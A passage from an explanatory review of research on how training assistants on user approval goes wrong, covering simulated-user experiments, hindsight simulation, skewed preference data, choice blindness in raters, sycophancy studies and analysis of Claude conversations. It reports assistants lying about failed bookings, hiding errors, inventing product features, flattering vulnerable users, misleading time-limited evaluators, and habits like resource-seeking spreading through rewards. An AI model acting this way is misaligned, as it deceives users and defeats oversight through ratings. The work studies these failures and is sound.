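To reduce the harmful behaviour, the researchers mixed examples from two public safety datasets into each round of training. The behaviour declined only a little, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data. The safety examples cover many situations, but none involves a gambler whose approval depends on being encouraged, so the assistant could learn from both them and the rest of the training data without much conflict.

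The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to filter the training data. Before each round of training, it removed any conversations it classified as harmful, whatever rating the user had given. They tried four versions, including one with a written set of principles and one that used harmful conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the assistant from learning to lie, and the assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead. In the Bali conversation, the assistant trained without a filter planned to praise the beaches and keep quiet about the error. The assistant trained with the filter returned to the subject of monkeys and planned to suggest other dates or destinations where the traveller might meet fewer of them.

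The filter was given the tool's error message, and its instructions stated that users could not see it and listed hidden errors as an example of deception. But the advice about monkeys doesn't look deceptive on its own, and a reader can only see the problem by comparing the reply with the failed search and with what the traveller originally wanted.

Filtering failed for another reason in the therapy and politics settings. The filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the assistant still learned to behave harmfully from borderline examples that passed. Each training round favoured the most encouraging of the remaining replies.

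Standard tests mostly failed to detect these changes. One sycophancy test adds a guess such as "I think the answer is..." to a quiz question and measures how much the guess changes the model's accuracy. Another asks for feedback on a poem, argument or mathematical solution that the user claims to like or to have written. Training often left scores on both tests, and on a test for toxic language, unchanged. The therapy assistant trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the starting model. Adding safety data made some assistants score better than the starting model, but they kept encouraging vulnerable patients.

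The tests probably missed the misbehavior because nothing in a quiz question resembles a failed booking or a gullible patient. It is less likely that the assistants misbehaved only in the situations they had trained on, because the assistant from the advice setting consistently lied about bookings, although it had never trained on them.

Asking the assistant to explain itself did not help much either. The researchers told the therapy assistant to write out its reasoning before answering and to keep questioning its own motives. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the patient, even after they changed a patient's notes to make that justification absurd. They call this "motivated reasoning" and warn that such explanations may not reflect what produced the answer. An assistant that polished the founder's plan might likewise explain, fluently and wrongly, that she needed a polished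 plan.

### What the simulated users leave out

Models following a prompt gave all the approval in these experiments. The researchers decided that users would dislike hearing about an error and that gameable patients would enjoy encouragement, so the experiments can't show how many real people would respond that way. This limitation matters less given the 2% result, since a small minority would be enough to produce the behavior. Williams and colleagues point to a concurrent study in which trained models misled real evaluators.

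A simulated user is an especially poor test of whether an AI system has changed what a user wants. When it stops asking about New York, it may have been persuaded, or the model playing it may just be continuing the conversation agreeably. It also has no actual trip to take and no intention beyond what its prompt contains, so it can't later regret the choice or realize that it meant something else.

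The assistants were small and now look dated. The same behaviour emerged in three Gemma 2 models from Google, the largest with 27 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to one 8-billion-parameter model. But we can infer little from these models about the ones people use today. A more capable assistant might have safety training that better resists this kind of pressure, or it might be better at finding the doubt that will change a traveller's mind.

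### Satisfied customers who bought the wrong product

The booking assistant's lie works because the user gives a rating before reaching the airport. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when approval comes too early. In its three tasks, a customer consults a chatbot before choosing a product, a restaurant or an online course. Each task offers three options, each with a price and eight features. The customer has to ask the chatbot about the features. The chatbot can see all the information available about them, but some is missing.

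Each customer has one firm requirement, and some also want the lowest price. The researchers score the choice with a formula that ignores how the customer feels about the conversation:

$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the customer buys nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the purchase fails the requirement} \\ \dfrac{\text{lowest price that meets the requirement}}{\text{price paid}} & \text{if the purchase meets it} \end{cases}$$

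In one example, the customer needs a television that plays 3D films. Two of the three sets do, at $1,807 and $1,475. The third costs $953, and its listing doesn't mention 3D. Buying the $1,475 set scores 1, and buying the $1,807 set scores 1,475/1,807, or about 0.82. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that all three sets played 3D films, so the customer chose the cheapest. If that set can't play them, the choice scores −1.

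The researchers trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and compared pairs of conversations, picking the one with more satisfying service. In the shopping task, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B in two ways, with a reward model and directly on the comparisons. As training went on, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. With a reward model, satisfaction finished at 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while utility fell to −0.71. With direct training on the comparisons, satisfaction finished at 0.95 and utility at −0.51.

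A customer who buys nothing scores zero, so on average these customers would have done better not to buy. The only negative score is −1, so at least 71% of customers advised by the first chatbot bought something that failed their requirement. In the restaurant and course tasks, satisfaction also rose as utility fell.

These answers are false. The chatbot understood that the customer wanted 3D films, and the request had no other reading. The researchers call the result a "positive illusion", in which the chatbot invents or exaggerates good features and leaves out bad ones. As in the booking experiments, the change barely showed up in a test of sycophancy. Llama-3-8B's answers shifted with the user's stated preferences 68.5% of the time before training and 70.0% after.

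### Foresight and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues trace the failure to the difference between two estimates of how well things will turn out. Leaving out some of their notation, the two are

$$\overrightarrow{V} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b^H}\big[EU(s;\theta^H)\big], \qquad \overleftarrow{V} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\big[EU(s;\theta^H)\big]$$

$s$ is the true state of the world, such as whether the cheap television plays 3D films. $\theta^H$ is what the customer wants, and $EU$ is the expected utility of what the customer goes on to do. The *foresight value* on the left averages this utility over the customer's beliefs after talking to the chatbot, $b^H$. The *hindsight value* on the right averages it over the predictions of a separate model of the world, $P^W$.

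Suppose the chatbot has left the customer 95% sure that the $953 set plays 3D films. The set scores 1 if it does, because it would be the cheapest suitable one, and −1 if it doesn't. The foresight value of buying it is therefore $0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (-1) = 0.90$. If the real chance is only 10%, the hindsight value is $0.10 - 0.90 = -0.80$. The chatbot can raise the foresight value just by sounding more confident.

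Training on immediate ratings rewards the foresight value. The researchers' alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, delays the rating until the simulated customer has made a choice and learned the outcome, which a world model predicts. The world model isn't given the conversation, so the chatbot can't influence its prediction by making false claims. The chatbot can still influence what the customer buys, but it now gets higher ratings for guiding the customer to a set that works.

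The world model doesn't have to be very accurate. If it wrongly put the chance of 3D at 30%, the purchase's estimated value would be −0.40 instead of −0.80, but no sales talk could raise that estimate. When the researchers replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the chatbot's own small model, utility in the shopping task was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger simulator and −0.71 for training on immediate ratings.

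How far the simulation looks ahead also matters. Suppose each later step counts for a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before, and the reward at each step lies between $\underline{r}$ and $\bar r$. If the rater sees $N$ steps of what follows, the comparison of two outcomes can be wrong by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline{r})}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 with no hindsight, about 3.1 with ten steps of hindsight and about 0.05 with fifty. A founder who rates the assistant after one meeting knows more than she did on Friday, but much less than she will after a year of running the company.

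### The human study

The researchers also tested the chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Half used a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained with simulated hindsight. Each person saw a list of products and a requirement, such as 8K resolution. They could ask the chatbot about the feature and the price, then decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement and could return it. The researchers counted a return as regret. Everyone, including those who hadn't bought anything, gave a second rating.

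| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

People gave both chatbots almost the same first ratings, although one gave far worse advice. A developer who looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, a person's first rating was not significantly related to how well the purchase served them.

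This is stronger evidence than simulated ratings alone, but it covers a narrow case. Nobody spent their own money, and the chatbot's replies were written in advance. Participants also worked from a requirement someone else gave them, so they had no unstated intention for the chatbot to misread and little reason to change their minds about what they needed. In the study, people approved of false answers and withdrew approval when they learned the truth.

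### What hindsight could do for the founder

Simulated hindsight could also help with a misread request, although the experiments don't test this. The founder, or a rater standing in for her, could read a simulation of Monday's meeting before rating the polished plan. In the simulation, an investor asks why no customer ever leaves, which would show the rater why polish was the wrong response. Developers could also simulate twenty meetings and average over them, so that one lenient investor would matter less.

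The simulation would need to include the meeting, though. The founder's sentence is unusually helpful because it mentions investors and Monday. If she had written only "Get my plan ready", the simulator would have to infer the plan's purpose and could make the same mistake as the assistant.

Hindsight may also be incomplete. Partial hindsight reveals only what happened with the option the customer chose, so the chatbot isn't penalized for hiding a better one. In one of the researchers' examples, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but a chatbot trained with partial hindsight claimed that only the $950 model did. The customer bought it, found that the racks adjusted, and had no reason to complain. That choice scored 770/950, or about 0.81, while the $770 model would have scored 1.

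The founder has the same problem, because she never sees the list of weaknesses she might have received. The researchers also tried a version that revealed all the options, which brought satisfaction and utility closer together. Showing every option is easy with three dishwashers, but a founder's assistant would have to produce both pieces of work and simulate the results of each.

### When the user's standard has moved

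Hindsight corrects the user's beliefs about what happened, but not a change in the standard she judges by. Both formulas above use the same $\theta^H$, and Liang and colleagues treat the customer's preferences as fixed. The prompt for their simulated customer describes the requirement as absolute, which leaves the chatbot little room to argue against it.

Suppose the customer were easier to persuade. The chatbot admits that the $953 listing doesn't mention 3D, then adds that hardly anybody watches 3D films at home any more. She decides she doesn't need the feature. The television arrives without it, and a week later she is delighted to have saved $522. The purchase scores −1 against her original requirement, but she rates it as excellent in hindsight, and learning more about the television won't lower her rating.

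The same weakness appears in the booking setting. Hindsight would expose the lie when the user reached the airport without a ticket. But a user who had been steered away from New York would stay home, see that it was raining in New York, and feel grateful for the advice. Training on hindsight could therefore stop the lying but leave the steering in place, much as the filter did. Alice would also still endorse her assistant after seeing everything that had happened to her.

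Developers could instead make the rater apply the original requirement, as the shopping experiments in effect do. But like other rules that hold the user to what she first wanted, this would also penalise honest advice, such as telling a customer who was never going to watch 3D films that she could do without 3D. A rater with hindsight can't tell honest advice from spin here, because either way the customer ends up well informed about the television and happy with it.

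### When the assistant's own answers skew the data

In the experiments so far, users' approval is unreliable because they are vulnerable or rate too early. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that approval can reinforce a trait nobody wants even when raters choose the better answer every time. Raters usually compare answers written by the assistant being trained. If its better answers also share an irrelevant trait, the comparisons will favour that trait too.

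To demonstrate this, the researchers trained a model called Qwen2.5-7B to respond in two ways to requests containing the words "can you". About half its answers were helpful and kept mentioning "AI", while the rest were poor or harmful and did not mention it. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 requests, and the researchers paired the best answer with the worst. Only the better answer mentioned AI in 41% of the pairs, and only the worse one did in 0.12%.

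When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. Twenty human raters judged about 1,000 sets of answers, and their choices showed the same pattern as GPT-4.1's, with only the best answer mentioning AI in 36% of cases and only the worst in 1.3%. But the comparisons didn't record why a rater chose an answer, so the reward model learned to reward both quality and the word "AI". When the researchers showed it pairs of similar answers, it gave the higher score to the one with "AI" 77% of the time.

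The habit then spread, as the share of answers that mention AI shows:

| Experiment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Main model, after further training | 19% | 100% |
| Main model, choosing the best of 16 answers | 20% | 60% |
| Answers with "AI" only slightly better, best of 16 | 11% | 33% |
| Habit not tied to "can you", best of 16 | 45% | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B without the habit, trained on the skewed comparisons | 10% | 21% |
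| Llama-3.2-3B without the habit, trained on the skewed comparisons | 11% | 15% |

The habit did not spread when answers with and without "AI" were about equally good. In those cases, reward models from other research groups preferred answers without "AI". They still picked more answers with "AI" from the main model, because those answers were better.

The researchers repeated the experiment with nine habits that were less innocent. Three models inserted political or social propaganda, three promoted Tesla, Coca-Cola or Nike, and three pursued goals such as keeping themselves running or acquiring resources. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made all nine habits more common.

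In these experiments, the assistant answers the right question and adds something irrelevant. None of them shows a wrong reading of the request, a false answer that wins approval or a change in what the user wants. But a preference for one reading could spread in the same way. Suppose an assistant polishes prose well but writes poor lists of weaknesses. Raters who know that the founder wanted weaknesses found might still prefer good polish to a useless list. Their comparisons would then train the reward model to favour polish, and it might still favour it after the assistant had learned to write good lists. In that case, the raters' approval would have made the wrong reading persist, even though none of them liked polish for its own sake.

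To detect the problem, Hahm and colleagues sample 512 answers to a request and check whether the model's internal representations of the high-reward and low-reward answers form separate clusters. If they do, the reward may depend on a habit found in only some of the answers. Across 200 requests, the method flagged 50 for the altered model and two for an ordinary one. The most common word pair in the flagged requests was "can you", so the method can help developers find what triggers a habit.

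The method is not yet reliable enough to use as an alarm, since only 44% of the requests it flagged contained the trigger, and it missed 44% of the requests that did. Answers can also form two groups simply because they differ in quality. A similar test on the founder's request would probably find one group of polished plans and another of critiques, but a developer couldn't learn from it which group the founder had wanted.

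Remedies that suppressed the habit also tended to suppress good answers, because the two came together. The researchers tried three reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features. With one, the habit reached 100% of answers, and those answers beat the original model's more than 90% of the time. The other two held the habit to 59% and 67%, but the answers won only 64% and 70% of the time. Collecting fresh comparisons from the updated model and training again worked slowly. The habit took hold as strongly as before in the second and third rounds. By the fifth it grew much less, but the quality of the answers also improved much less.

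The researchers created this link on purpose and did not settle whether ordinary training would produce one. A small skew in the data might be enough. When they mixed skewed pairs into a normal set of comparisons, the habit spread about as far as it had with the original data even when only 5% of the pairs were skewed. Checking for such a link in the founder's case would require polished plans and lists of weaknesses of equal quality, which the assistant's own answers may not include.

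## Experiments on the people who give approval

In most of the training experiments, a model played the person giving approval. Real people might be harder to fool. If the founder wanted the AI to find weaknesses and it polished her work instead, she might notice at once and withhold her thumbs-up. Psychologists have studied a similar mistake for two decades, and a recent experiment tested people doing the work of raters.

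### Swapped answers

For *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) recruited 50 people online. Each read 20 short exchanges from a public collection that Anthropic had built for training, saw two answers to each and picked the better one. For ten of the exchanges, a second page showed one answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. In four of those ten, that answer was the one the participant had rejected.

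Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (91% went undetected), and 39 of the 50 people objected to none. In one exchange about why people call Lucifer the morning star, a participant picked an answer about the planet Venus, which shines in the morning sky and came to be associated with the Devil. The next page showed the other answer, which claims that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The participant praised its "specific and accurate information" and cited the remark about brightness, which appeared only in the rejected answer.

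But 91% overstates how often people adopted an answer they had rejected. Wu used models to sort the justifications by the answer they matched, and checked the results by hand:

| What the participant wrote | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the answer they had picked | 9% |
| Reasons that matched the answer they had picked | 34.5% |
| Reasons that matched the rejected answer on the page | 21% |
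| Reasons too vague to match either, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |

Only the people in the third row clearly defended the rejected answer. Those in the second row may have written from memory without rereading the page. Others may have noticed something odd and blamed the website. Nine participants who had raised no objections later described the manipulation in a questionnaire.

The task also gave people little reason to care, because they were judging short answers to strangers' questions. Their choices matched the collection's existing labels only 56% of the time, so many of the pairs were probably close. A swap is easy to miss when someone likes both answers about equally. The study was small, had a single author, and required written reasons, which ordinary rating work often doesn't.

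### Choice blindness and constructed preferences

Johansson, Hall and colleagues introduced this effect, *choice blindness*, in 2005. Participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women, picked the face they found more attractive in each, and explained each choice while holding the photograph. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 87% of the swaps went undetected at the time and 70% still had not been detected after the experiment. Some people justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had.

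Researchers have since found the effect in other settings. *Magic on the Menu* describes a supermarket version in which shoppers tasted two jams and chose one. The experimenters then turned over the double-ended jar, so the shoppers' next taste was of the jam they had rejected. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* lists replications with moral decisions and reports of symptoms. People notice more of the swaps when they hold firmer views. In the work on moral attitudes that Wu cites, participants detected between a third and a half of them.

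One explanation is that people often construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever is in front of them, instead of recalling one they already had. The psychologist Paul Slovic developed this idea of *constructed preferences*. Wu also cites a 1977 experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position, and the reasons they gave were differences that did not exist. The participant who defended the Lucifer answer may have been equally sincere, and may have found a reason by looking at the answer when asked why it was good.

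An undetected swap can also alter what people choose later. Wu cites a 2014 study in which swapped preferences for faces carried over into later choices, and a 2013 study in which secretly reversing people's answers to a political survey shifted their voting intentions. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes earlier findings that, within seconds, people come to like the swapped-in option more.

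People seem to like an option more when they believe they chose it themselves. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes an experiment in which people picked between options they could not consciously see. They later rated the options they had "chosen" more highly, but not when they believed a computer had chosen for them.

In studies of this kind, an existing preference can look like a new one. Suppose someone rates two jams equally, picks one and then rates it higher. Picking it may have made her like it more, or she may have liked it slightly more all along and the first ratings missed it. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* explains that blind choices avoid this problem because they can't reveal an existing preference. Swaps should avoid it too, since any existing preference would favour the option the person originally picked.

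### What the founder might miss

On Friday evening the founder is in a similar position to Wu's participants. She has one document, and the assistant presents it as what she asked for. If someone asks her whether it is good, she can find reasons to say yes in the smoother summary and the lack of jargon.

She has more at stake than someone comparing answers about Lucifer, and she may have been dreading Monday for a week, which should help her notice, though it is unclear how much. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that personal relevance made no difference, but its finding covers only young people. Unlike Wu's participants, who had seen both answers moments earlier, she has never seen a list of weaknesses and can compare the polished plan only with her memory of what she wanted.

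If she misses the mistake, the first form of endorsement hacking could lead to the second. She may come to want polish by Sunday because she believes she asked for it, even if the assistant never mentions investors. Nobody has tested this whole sequence with requests to an assistant. The evidence comes from separate experiments on missed swaps and later choices, mostly with faces and survey answers.

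This is another reason to have her record her purpose before she sees any answer. If developers ask on Sunday what her purpose was, she may sincerely describe the document she received.

### Model judges and mislabelled comparisons

Wu also tested fifteen models as raters, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each model compared pairs of answers and explained its choices. Wu then calmly and falsely told the model that it had preferred the other answer. Nine of the models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time.

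The models could check the claim against their own earlier replies, which were still in the conversation. When those replies gave only the choice, without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate for false claims rose from 1.5% to 52%. Three other models became significantly easier to mislead, though six still caught nearly every false claim.

Pressure changed the models' choices much more often than false claims did. When Wu described the model's choice correctly but called the other answer much better and suggested reconsidering, the median model switched 91% of the time. These models were judging answers to other people's questions, so the results concern their reliability as raters, not how an assistant interprets a request.

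Wu also tested how mislabelled comparisons affect reward models by swapping the winner and loser in a randomly chosen share of about 160,000 training comparisons. Swapping 10% reduced the smaller of two models' accuracy in predicting human choices by only 0.9 percentage points, and swapping 30% reduced it by 4.5 points. But swapping just 16% halved the average gap between that model's scores for winning and losing answers. Halving the gap for the larger model required swapping 33%.

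The founder's example shows how accuracy can hold up while the gap shrinks. Raters who prefer polish 73% of the time give it a lead of about one point, as before. After a random 30% of the labels are swapped, polish wins

$$0.73 \times 0.7 + 0.27 \times 0.3 \approx 0.59$$

of the comparisons, and the gap falls to about 0.37. The reward model still ranks polish first, so a test that checks only the ranking gives the same result, even though nearly two thirds of the gap has gone. With half the labels swapped, the gap disappears.

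Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. The model trained with half its labels swapped did no better than picking at random, as judged by a reward model trained on the original labels. But the scores it gave its own picks still rose as it had more answers to choose from, so to a developer watching those scores, the answers would have appeared to improve steadily.

A rating website normally records the first click, which in Wu's experiment was the participant's real choice, so the results don't show that 91% of training labels are unreliable. Random errors also can't create a preference for polish, because they shrink the gap between two readings whichever is ahead. Endorsement hacking needs raters to share a bias, for instance towards whatever looks better on the page. Wu's results give one hint of such a bias in the reward model itself, which tended to score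 longer answers higher even after training on labels that were pure noise.

### Assistants that take the user's side

Wu's participants had no personal stake in the questions. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked people about conflicts in their own lives. The paper appeared in *Science* in March 2026 and adds a third experiment to the two in the team's 2025 preprint, for a total of 2,405 participants.

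The researchers first measured how often assistants endorse what a user has done or plans to do. They tested eleven models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all of which now have successors. On requests for personal advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action in 39% of cases, and the models' average was about 48 percentage points higher. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of a set of potentially harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

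Those rates come with two caveats. For the advice requests and harmful actions, the researchers counted only answers that clearly approved or disapproved. For a typical model, that left 885 of 3,027 advice requests. On the Reddit posts, the models had to give a verdict without the qualifications they might add in conversation.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either affirmed their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, they recalled a real conflict and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed GPT-4o to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. Participants then rated themselves and the reply on scales that mostly ran from 1 to 7. Compared with the criticised group, the affirmed group differed as follows:

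| | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone of reply varied | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own conflict, live conversation | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Repairing the relationship meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's behaviour. In messages that participants wrote to the other person, 75% of the criticised group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the affirmed group.

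Participants also rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the affirming assistant more, and were 13% more willing to return to it. They rated a reply lower when the researchers labelled it as coming from an AI rather than a human, but the label didn't change how much the reply influenced their judgement. A developer therefore can't assume that a lower-rated answer has less influence.

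The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The differences may therefore arise partly because criticism made people more willing to apologise. Apologising is also not always right, and in the live conversations nobody had established who was at fault. But the researchers assigned the assistant's stance at random, so participants could learn nothing about their own conflicts from its verdict, and they still moved towards it. The participants were all in the United States, and the ratings measured what they intended to do. Each person saw only one stance, so the study compares average ratings, not choices between the two stances.

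This experiment comes closest to showing a change in what users want, since people became less willing to apologise and approved of the assistant that had this effect. It doesn't show whether the assistant misread them. Someone who asks "Was I wrong to leave her off the guest list?" may want an honest opinion or comfort, and the researchers did not record which. Affirmation would be a misreading only for those who wanted an honest opinion.

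### Raters under time limits

An older experiment tested whether training makes wrong answers harder for human evaluators to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. They hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to check each answer against the story. They also hired ten students, who had ten minutes to check each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

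After training, the evaluators approved more of the models' work, but its accuracy barely improved. They also accepted more of the work that was wrong:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong work accepted before training | Wrong work accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general human preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, earlier judgements on the same kind of task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
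| Programs, the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained story model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, to support its wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote programs that were harder to read, and even faulty ones could pass every test an evaluator wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so a lack of effort does not explain their mistakes.

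Many researchers took this as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious problems. The average story had about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the program cut each one to fewer than 500 during training. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 89% of the shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story. In a rerun of the original set-up, the trained model learned to answer with the same letter about 98% of the time.

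Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment that used general preferences, this time giving both models the full story. They also used a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the models in the other two settings.

They attribute the original result in this setting entirely to the missing text, but one of their tests also points to another cause. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy fell to near chance, but the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy, so the newer model or the new instructions must have made some difference. In the programming task, training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if flaws of this kind explained most of the effect there.

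*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes a reply in which the original researchers defend their design. They argue that such cuts are common outside the largest companies, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters with no time to check a long text.

The experiment is now poor evidence about what ordinary training does. It still shows that capable people with a financial incentive to judge correctly can approve more work even when the work has not improved. The participants judged false answers to questions someone else had set, so none of their own requests could have been misread.

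The flaw in the story task resembles the founder's problem more closely than the original result does. Without the story, the reward model could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so training favoured whatever sounded convincing. A rater who doesn't know the founder's purpose can't distinguish them either. Chandna and colleagues could supply the missing stories because the dataset already contained them, but the founder's purpose usually isn't in the data.

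## Observations of deployed assistants

Developers of deployed assistants can see what users typed, what the assistant replied and sometimes how users rated the reply. These records rarely show what users meant, so they are better evidence of what users approve of than of whether the assistant understood them.

### What Claude's users approved of

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, during a week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. The team looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Claude could distort beliefs by agreeing that a colleague's social media posts prove a campaign of surveillance. It might call a user's partner toxic and tell the user to leave, replacing the user's judgement of the relationship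 with its own. Or it might write a message to an ex-partner that the user sends unchanged, although it doesn't express what the user feels.

To protect privacy, models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 discarded those irrelevant to the question, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on such a short scale.

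A transcript seldom shows what someone values, so the researchers mostly graded the *potential* for distortion. They counted distortion as actual only when the user's own words pointed to it, such as when someone said that Claude had opened their eyes to a conspiracy, or said "it wasn't me" about a message they had sent. They then graded more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 the same way, all of which users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

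The rates in the table come from the December sample, and the severe rates are those given in Anthropic's summary of the study. The last two columns compare the share of thumbs-up among the rated conversations with the average for all of them.

| What was distorted | Severe potential | Signs that it happened | Thumbs-up where potential was moderate or severe | Thumbs-up where it seems to have happened |
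|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found | Above average | Far below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 | Above average | Far below average |

Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But at Claude's rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In the simulated thumbs-up training, an assistant learned the behaviour even when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

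The ratings diverge once the distortion seems to have happened. Users who had adopted false beliefs gave more thumbs-up than average, while users whose judgements or actions had gone against their own values gave far fewer.

Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers found the cases. People who have acted against their values often reveal it by expressing regret, and someone who has just written "I regretted it instantly" is unlikely to be pleased with the assistant. If a user never realised that a message she sent misrepresented her, the researchers could count her only among the potential cases, which users rated above average. Approval therefore fell only when users had noticed the harm.

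Some of the regretful users had sent a message that Claude wrote, seen how the other person took it, and come back to the same conversation. Their complaints are hindsight judgements made in real life, and they support the idea that seeing the consequences improves a rating. But consequences can correct a rating only if the user connects them with the advice. In the December sample, people acted on their false beliefs by ending relationships and sending confrontational messages. Some lost money or friends as a result, but most of these people kept their beliefs.

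### Other explanations for the ratings

The researchers could not learn how the same users would have rated a franker reply. A user who was delighted when Claude took her side might have been just as happy with tactful disagreement. The experiments did make that comparison, and people rated affirming assistants higher than critical ones, which is consistent with the observational evidence.

The users who rate replies are also unusual. Suppose a certain kind of reply goes to 1,000 users, of whom 30 are pleased enough to press thumbs-up and 10 are annoyed enough to press thumbs-down. Its rating is 75% positive, but that excludes the other 960 users. Ratings also covered whole conversations, so a user may have been reacting to something other than the passage that raised the concern. A difference in subject matter is a less likely explanation, because the same pattern appeared in every domain.

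The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, and rose sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the rise took several months, and a new model should have had its effect at once. The share also rose within the highest-risk subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't explain all of the increase. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as Claude made fewer basic mistakes, fewer people may have sent ratings to complain about them, so that personal conversations made up a larger share of those rated. Sharma and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations, and the trend is poor evidence that training on approval made Claude worse.

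### Which failure the study observed

The distorted beliefs mostly involved sycophancy. Claude usually agreed with something the user already suspected, and seldom made things up. Distorted value judgements come closest to a change in what the user wants, but the evidence for them is thin. The researchers found signs of them among the rated conversations but none in the December sample.

Some of the distorted actions could be due to wrong readings. A woman who asks "What should I say to him?" may want a message that will get a reply, or one that says what she feels. If Claude writes the first and she meant the second, she may send it with relief and only later decide that it didn't sound like her. That would be the same error as in the case of the founder's business plan. But the same complaint could come from a user who wanted a clever message, got one, and regretted having wanted it. The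 study did not record what people had meant to ask for.

Anthropic emphasises that these users were active participants. They asked "Am I wrong?" and "Write this for me", and Claude obliged. This makes some of the cases hard to call failures. The researchers count regularly turning to Claude for verdicts on right and wrong as potential distortion, but some people want a verdict from an adviser they trust and would still want it after thinking it over. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings may partly reflect a lasting wish to defer. For users with that wish, approval would be a better guide than the researchers' grading. Other users approved of handing over a decision and later regretted it, and at the moment of approval the two groups look much the same.

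### What a preference model rewards

Thumbs-up ratings do harm in training only if they affect the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, or reward models, to see which answers a developer's own reward would score highly. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

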